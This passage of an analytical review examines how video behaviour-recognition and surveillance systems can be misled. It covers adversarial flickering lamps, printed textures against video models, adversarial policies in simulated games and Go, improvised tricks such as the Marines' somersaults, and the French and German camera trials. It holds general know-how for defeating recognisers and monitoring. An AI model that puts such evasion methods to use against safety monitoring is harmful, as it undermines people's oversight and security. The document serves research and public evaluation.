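The computed noise lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but its design accounted for only 3 to 7 of them. Computing it could take up to 902 queries to the pose estimator per frame. The attack is not directly comparable with SMART, which had full access to its target, but the results suggest that misleading a recogniser by altering the picture is much harder than doing so by editing the joints directly.

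### A flickering lamp

A lamp can change every frame of a video without touching the file. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, added the same colour shift to every pixel of a frame and let the shift vary from one frame to the next:

$$\hat{x}_t(i,j)=x_t(i,j)+\delta_t$$

Here $x_t(i,j)$ is the colour of pixel $(i,j)$ in frame $t$, and $\delta_t$ is a shift in red, green and blue. For I3D's 90 frames, the attack consists of 270 numbers.

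A uniform shift adds change over time without adding shapes to the picture. A simplified filter that subtracts each frame from the next normally gives zero for a motionless wall, but under the lamp it gives $\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t$ at every pixel. The network has learned to use changes over time to recognise what people are doing, and a search can find a sequence of shifts that pushes it towards the wrong activity. The search also penalises large shifts and abrupt changes between frames to make the flicker less noticeable.

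In digital tests, a flicker computed for a specific video always misled I3D, with an average shift of about 1 per cent of the brightness range. A single pattern intended for any video needed much larger shifts. The table shows the percentage of videos that I3D got wrong with this pattern and with the strongest random flicker at the same limit.

| Largest shift allowed | Computed flicker | Random flicker |
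|---|---|---|
| 5% of the range | 26 | 12 |
| 10% | 58 | 24 |
| 15% | 78 | 34 |
| 20% | 93 | 48 |

At the highest limit, random flicker alone spoiled almost half of the classifications, so the 93 per cent figure overstates the value of the computation. That figure also depends on the flicker starting on the right frame. A lamp in a room cannot be synchronised with the network's frames, so the researchers computed another pattern that works from any starting point. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time, also in a digital test.

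The researchers then filmed a person performing actions in the light of a colour LED bulb controlled over Wi-Fi. They kept the bulb at about half brightness so that it could become both brighter and dimmer, and corrected for the camera's different sensitivity to each colour. They also smoothed the light pattern because a bulb takes time to change.

In one demonstration, I3D correctly recognised ironing until the flicker began and then labelled it "drawing". The change took time because each prediction uses 90 frames (3.6 seconds of video at 25 frames a second). The researchers had computed this flicker from an earlier recording of a similar scene, so they knew roughly where the action would happen and what it would be. They also demonstrated a general pattern that needed no such recording, but people could see it.

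Pony and colleagues present the lamp tests as example videos and one graph, without a success rate, so the tests show that a real lamp can change the label but not how often it does. In a caption in their 2023 survey, Nguyen and colleagues attribute a figure of 93 per cent to the bulb, but that figure comes from the digital test. The bulb must also supply enough of the scene's light for the camera to pick up its changes, so the method would probably do little outdoors in daylight.

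*NetFlick* (2023) extends the idea to cameras that compress video with a neural network before classifying it. It too uses an LED bulb in the same room as the camera.

### A printed pattern on current video models

The best quantified evidence from a real camera comes from a printed pattern. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) designed a texture to stick on an object and tested it on recent video models, including V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2. The models either named the current action or predicted the next one. An attack counted as a success when a previously correct answer became wrong.

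In digital tests on unseen videos of people handling objects, the texture succeeded against V-JEPA 2 35 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a black patch and 5 per cent for a random one. The researchers then printed the texture, attached it to real objects and filmed people using them. In these recordings it succeeded 28 per cent of the time for the current action and 32 per cent for the next one. Pasting the texture digitally onto their own recordings gave success rates of 26 and 32 per cent, so printing seems to have hardly weakened the attack, which is unusual among the physical designs tested on people and cars.

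The success rates are low, and Xia and colleagues had full access to the models. They give no success rate for a plain printed patch, so part of the effect may come from covering the object. A printed texture made with the older method of averaging over views did nearly as well, at 23 and 29 per cent. Accounting for the texture's movement through the video made a much larger difference. In digital tests of predicting the next action, a version optimised at a fixed spot in the middle of the frame averaged 7 per cent across three models, compared with 41 per cent for the full method.

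### Anomaly scores and altered frames

Anomaly detectors typically score each frame for how unusual it is. *FrameShield* (2025) describes a digital attack that repeatedly adjusts the video to raise the scores of normal frames and lower those of abnormal ones. This could hide an incident or overwhelm the operator with false alarms. The attacker must alter the video itself, which a person in front of the camera cannot do.

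An operator can look for signs of such changes. *USAD* (2026) compares a group of suspect frames with clean frames from videos of the same activity and tests whether the two groups differ statistically. In a digital test on 65 videos of archery and people applying eye make-up, it detected 81.5 per cent of the altered videos and raised no false alarms. An operator may not have clean footage of the same activity, and the test did not include flickering lamps or unusual movements.

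### Postures that make a trained agent fail

The strongest evidence that body position alone can mislead a trained model comes from simulated games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat humanoid agents that had learned by playing against each other. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner receives the blocker's joint positions as numbers, so no camera is involved.

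The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The blocker learned this in less than 3 per cent of the runner's training time. To test whether the blocker's posture was responsible, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its position with a fixed, typical value. The table gives the percentage of games the blocker won.

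| Blocker | Runner receives its position | Runner receives a fixed value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 78 |
| Adversarial | 86 | 1 |

When the runner could not observe the blocker's posture, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost always beat the adversarial one, to which it had often lost. The adversarial blocker was therefore winning through the runner's observations of its posture rather than by physically obstructing it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games.

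*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar effect in a simpler simulation, where a simulated person learned to make a robot freeze by loitering near a corner. These movements are closer to what a person could do than SMART's tiny shifts are. But Gleave and colleagues needed 20 million steps of play against an unchanging runner to train each opponent, and a person cannot practise that much against a surveillance system.

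Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. The researchers then trained a new blocker that won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

The same pattern appears in the board game Go. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary won 65 per cent of games against a version of the program KataGo already trained on adversarial positions. After KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, another adversary still won 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

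## Improvised behaviour against deployed monitoring

The laboratory attacks on action recognition mostly relied on long computer searches, but people have also misled monitoring systems by improvising. In the best-known case, US Marines reached a prototype sentry robot by somersaulting and hiding under a box. It is much less clear whether improvisation works against the behaviour-detecting cameras on trial in European cities, because operators have seldom measured how often these cameras miss people who are not trying to evade them.

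### Eight Marines and a robot

In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how Marines tested software for detecting people. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing the software to recognise people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, Marines tried to touch a robot before the software detected them.

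All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box while giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. A WashU review of the book (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards.

Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, where a model trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. The software had learned what people look like when they walk, and a somersaulting body has a different outline and moves differently. The somersaults are the clearest test of behaviour because the box and the tree also covered part of the body.

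The published accounts do not include how often the software detected Marines who walked up to it on the seventh day without using a trick. If it missed such Marines with probability $m$, it would miss eight in a row with probability $m^8$, which reaches 5 per cent only if $m$ is at least 0.69. So the tricks probably helped, unless the software was very poor. But this calculation assumes that the eight attempts were independent, when the two Marines under the box made one attempt between them and a sensor fault would have helped all eight.

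The anecdote is good evidence that software trained on a narrow set of examples can fail badly on behaviour those examples don't cover, but weak evidence about current surveillance cameras. Their detectors usually learn from large photo collections that include people sitting, crouching and partly hidden. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the results did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

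### False activity that looks real

A person can generate signals that register as ordinary activity, instead of behaving in a way that is unfamiliar to the system. Simon Weckert, the Berlin artist who later made the flowery anti-surveillance shirt, pulled a cart of 99 phones through the streets, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the movement of phones, so a group of phones moving at walking pace can look like a queue of cars. Some people doubted the stunt, but in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert confirmed that it was real.

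Weckert's trick worked only under narrow conditions. Android Authority reports that every phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. The jam did not appear if the cart stopped or if a vehicle drove past at normal speed. One passing car was apparently enough to outweigh 99 phones, so he needed an empty street.

Faking activity can also work for a while and then fail. In May 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees from its wealth- and investment-management unit. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) quotes regulatory filings that describe "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". Pringle (2024), in *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees*, also reports that the bank found staff faking activity instead of working.

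It is unclear from the filings whether the employees used a device or a program, or how the bank found out. Keystrokes are only a rough sign of work, and an employer can compare them with the emails, documents and calls that real work produces. A computer that registers typing all afternoon but produces nothing would stand out. The success rate cannot be estimated from this case because only the employees the bank caught are known.

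### France's trial around the 2024 Olympics

The French trial, which ran under the law of May 2023, is the best-documented use of behaviour-detecting cameras on the general public. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), covers the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. Their software was designed to detect listed events, such as someone entering a closed area, rather than anything unusual. The table gives some of the results, with police figures from the Paralympics, RATP figures from the Olympics and SNCF figures from six events.

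| Operator | Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP | Person in a closed area | 1,222 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP | Crowd too dense | 305 | 41 | 12% |
| RATP | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF | Person in a closed area | 660 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF | Abandoned object | 206 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police | Crowd too dense | 359 | 42 | 10% |

The software worked best on events defined by a simple measurement, such as a person's position, and badly on events that depended on what someone had done or meant to do. To recognise an abandoned bag, for example, it had to determine whether the owner had left. It also sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for objects. It detected fallen people so poorly that the Paris police dropped that function before the operational phase. In Cannes, it once mistook a pavement for a person on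 the ground.

Even correct alerts were rarely useful. RATP staff passed only 14 of their 1,569 correct Olympic alerts to the security control room. Many intrusions in the trial were by people allowed to be there, such as maintenance workers. At SNCF, 81 of the 102 objects the software correctly reported during the Olympics were cleaning equipment.

None of these figures is a miss rate. RATP's software correctly reported 1,222 intrusions, but nobody knows how many took place. It missed 6 per cent if there were 1,300, and half if there were 2,444. Measuring the miss rate would have required people to watch the same video and record every intrusion.

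The evaluation committee repeatedly asked for such checks on a sample of footage, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. The committee also wanted staff to stage intrusions, small fires and abandoned objects to see whether the software reported them. One of the few checks took place at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, where the software reported two police patrols in a closed area and the police later confirmed that no others had entered that day. Detecting both patrols is a good result, but two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

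Some operators also chose settings that made misses more likely. To avoid a flood of alerts, RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Games, so their absence does not show that no crowd surged. Darkness and high camera positions made detection worse too, and heavy rain forced operators to switch some cameras off.

The French Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. A paper from the Assemblée nationale discusses a further trial for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

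### Mannheim, Hamburg and Berlin

Since 2018, police in Mannheim, in south-west Germany, have been testing software meant to detect violence. According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy*, it classifies behaviour from a "digital skeleton", much like the joint-based recognisers described earlier. The project trained it to recognise hitting, kicking and strangling.

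AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police* reports that officers at first switched the feature off because it flagged so many movements, and that it later reported hugs as strangling. Real fights were too rare to provide enough training examples, so officers also filmed themselves play-fighting. Software trained on staged punches may do worse on real ones, much as the DARPA system did worse on Marines who stopped walking. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Evaluation of video surveillance in Mannheim not until 2027*, a conclusive evaluation is due in early 2027.

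Hamburg has tested the same software at Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. Euro Security reports that police officers view each alert and decide whether the situation is dangerous. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026) records some results given at a hearing in Berlin's state parliament in June 2026. Philipp Knopp, a researcher who studied the Hamburg test, said that over three months the software had reported one suspected crime, 11 incidents relevant to the police and more than 1,000 others. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, put the total at 1,400 alerts, which would make fewer than 1 per cent relevant. The Hamburg police collected these figures but do not consider them very reliable. The figures also exclude incidents that the software missed.

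A high share of false alerts is hard to avoid when real incidents are rare. Suppose that a share $b$ of all scenes contains a real incident, that the software reports a share $s$ of those incidents, and that the police want a share $q$ of alerts to be genuine. The share $f$ of harmless scenes that trigger an alert must then satisfy

$$f\leq s\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Marx imagined 100,000 people a day crossing Berlin's Alexanderplatz, with perhaps 100 real incidents, and set a target that three in every four alerts be genuine. To meet that target while catching 80 per cent of the incidents, the software could raise a false alert for only about one in 3,700 harmless scenes. Marx said that current research does not achieve this on real footage. A higher alert threshold would bring the software closer to the target, but it would also miss more incidents, even when nobody was trying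 to evade it.

Berlin changed its police law in December 2025 to allow similar systems. A paper from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin gives August 2026 as the target date for the first site, Kottbusser Tor, and the end of 2026 for Warschauer Brücke. At the June hearing the police were still preparing these pilots and had no results. They planned to evaluate the pilots themselves, which an opposition member criticised because the police have an interest in the outcome.

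### Subtracting ordinary misses

Suppose a woman crawls across a closed area and the software raises no alert. Crawling may have prevented the alert, but the software might also have missed her if she had walked. Only a comparison of crawling and walking can show whether crawling made the difference.

For example, volunteers could walk across the area 20 times and crawl across it 20 times, in the same light and in view of the same camera. If the software misses 8 of the walks and 14 of the crawls, the miss rates are 40 and 70 per cent. The formula used earlier for the wrapped Peugeot gives the share of otherwise successful detections that crawling prevented:

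$$h=\frac{0.70-0.40}{1-0.40}=0.50$$

The raw figure of 70 per cent would overstate the effect. With only 20 trials of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

This calculation is impossible for the cameras in the French and German trials because their rate of ordinary misses is unknown. If someone behaved strangely in front of one of them and no alert followed, that would be weak evidence that the behaviour had worked. The staged tests that the French committee wanted would have measured the rate of ordinary misses.

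### Unusual behaviour or normal behaviour

A classifier trained on a fixed list of activities can miss anything not on the list. Markus Müller, who leads the Mannheim project, told the Berlin hearing that his system would not react to someone walking through a pedestrian zone with a rifle raised, because nobody had trained it to. The project's team hopes to add weapons to the list. The system would probably not report somersaulting either, although an unlisted movement can resemble a listed one, as hugging resembled strangling.

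An anomaly detector has the opposite weakness, because a somersault that a classifier ignores could be unusual enough to trigger an immediate alert. The table shows how each kind of software is expected to respond if it works as intended, not measured results.

| Behaviour | Classifier for hitting, kicking and strangling | Anomaly detector for a busy square | Closed-area rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking across the square | No alert | No alert | No alert |
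| Kicking someone | Alert | Probably an alert | No alert |
| Somersaulting across the square | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Walking calmly into a closed area | No alert | Perhaps an alert | Alert |

The choice between classifiers and anomaly detectors is difficult for the operator too. If an anomaly detector flags the most unusual 0.1 per cent of 100,000 daily scenes, it produces 100 alerts a day even when nothing is wrong. What counts as unusual also depends on the place, since a ball game may be normal in one square and rare in another. Müller doubts that anyone can define "atypical" movement, so his project trains on specific acts.

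Someone who wants to avoid both kinds of software has to behave in ways that are neither on the classifier's list nor unusual. Let $s_k(x)$ be the classifier's score for listed activity $k$ when a person behaves in manner $x$, and let $a(x)$ be the anomaly score. With alert thresholds $\tau$ and $\kappa$, the behaviours that trigger neither alert are

$$N=\{x:\; s_k(x)<\tau \text{ for every } k,\; a(x)<\kappa\}$$

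Let $G$ be the set of behaviours that would achieve the person's purpose. She needs a behaviour that is in both $N$ and $G$. Someone who only wants to cross a station has plenty of choice because she can walk normally, but an attacker has almost no choice because an attack involves the movements that the software is designed to detect. Müller acknowledged that his system cannot prevent the first blow and can only help police arrive before the violence gets worse.

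Some harmful acts look the same as harmless ones. Marx pointed out that a camera can hardly distinguish a person running for a bus from one running away, because it cannot detect intention. Heise's *Surveillance in Berlin* reports that Berlin's plans include alerts for "loitering without reason". The software would have to distinguish loitering from waiting for a bus or a friend, and the difference may not be visible. A person with a plausible reason to be somewhere can therefore avoid suspicion without special skill, whatever her real purpose.

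Acting normally does not prevent an alert that depends only on position, such as one for entering a closed area. Improvised movement may not either, since moving branches, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts at Vaires-sur-Marne. Software that sensitive might well have reacted to a somersaulting Marine or a moving cardboard box, though it would also have raised many false alarms.

People who have nothing to hide are also under pressure to act normally. People interviewed about the Hamburg test said that dangling one's legs while sitting could trigger an unwanted alert. Knopp said that alerts for people lying on the ground mainly affected homeless people, who cannot easily go elsewhere.

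### Gaps in combined systems and human review

An operator can run a classifier and an anomaly detector together and raise an alert if either one flags something. As with separate visible-light and thermal detectors, this helps only when the two miss different incidents. A person who deliberately acts normally makes both more likely to miss the same incident. The false alerts from the two systems also add up, which pressures the operator to raise the thresholds.

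Combining systems works better when they measure different things. A passing car exposed Weckert's false traffic jam because it was moving faster than the phones. A door sensor or a patrol could similarly reveal a camera's error, because neither depends on how a person's movements look on video.

Anyone watching would have recognised the giggling Marines under their box at once, but one purpose of the software is to choose which cameras people watch. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, so if its software raises no alert, a person may never see the scene. Reviewing alerts can therefore remove false alarms but cannot recover most misses.

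People do not always review the alerts either. During the 2024 Cannes Film Festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time and received an alert every 30 seconds on average, day and night. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, or 69 per cent, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

An incident leads to a response only if the software detects it, an officer opens the alert and the officer judges it correctly. Suppose that the software detects 80 per cent of incidents and officers judge 90 per cent of those they view correctly. If they open 69 per cent of alerts, as in Cannes, the share that gets a response is

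$$0.80\times0.69\times0.90\approx0.50$$

Half the incidents would go unanswered even though the software and the officers were each right most of the time. Cannes later raised the alert threshold to make the work manageable. This should have let officers open a larger share of alerts, but it probably also meant that more incidents never triggered one.

Speakers at the Berlin hearing disagreed about how well officers judge what they see. Marx warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions. Müller replied that the Mannheim officers do not follow alerts blindly, since they would soon tire of sending patrols to places where nothing was happening. Knopp thought that officers are sceptical while the technology is visibly unreliable but may become less sceptical as it improves. He had not been allowed to observe the control room in Hamburg, so he could not settle the question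 in his study.

When nearly all alerts are false, officers may be more likely to dismiss a real one than to believe a false one. The French software made this mistake harder to avoid because it named the type of event without marking the person or object in the image. If the people in the image appear to be behaving normally, an officer may not find what triggered a correct alert. RATP would have liked the software to add markings, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without being influenced.

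A correct alert helps only if someone can respond in time. SNCF did not use the software in stations where staff could not reach the scene quickly. A person who avoids a live alert may still be on the recording. RATP normally keeps images from its public areas for three days, and investigators can examine them if someone reports an incident in that time.
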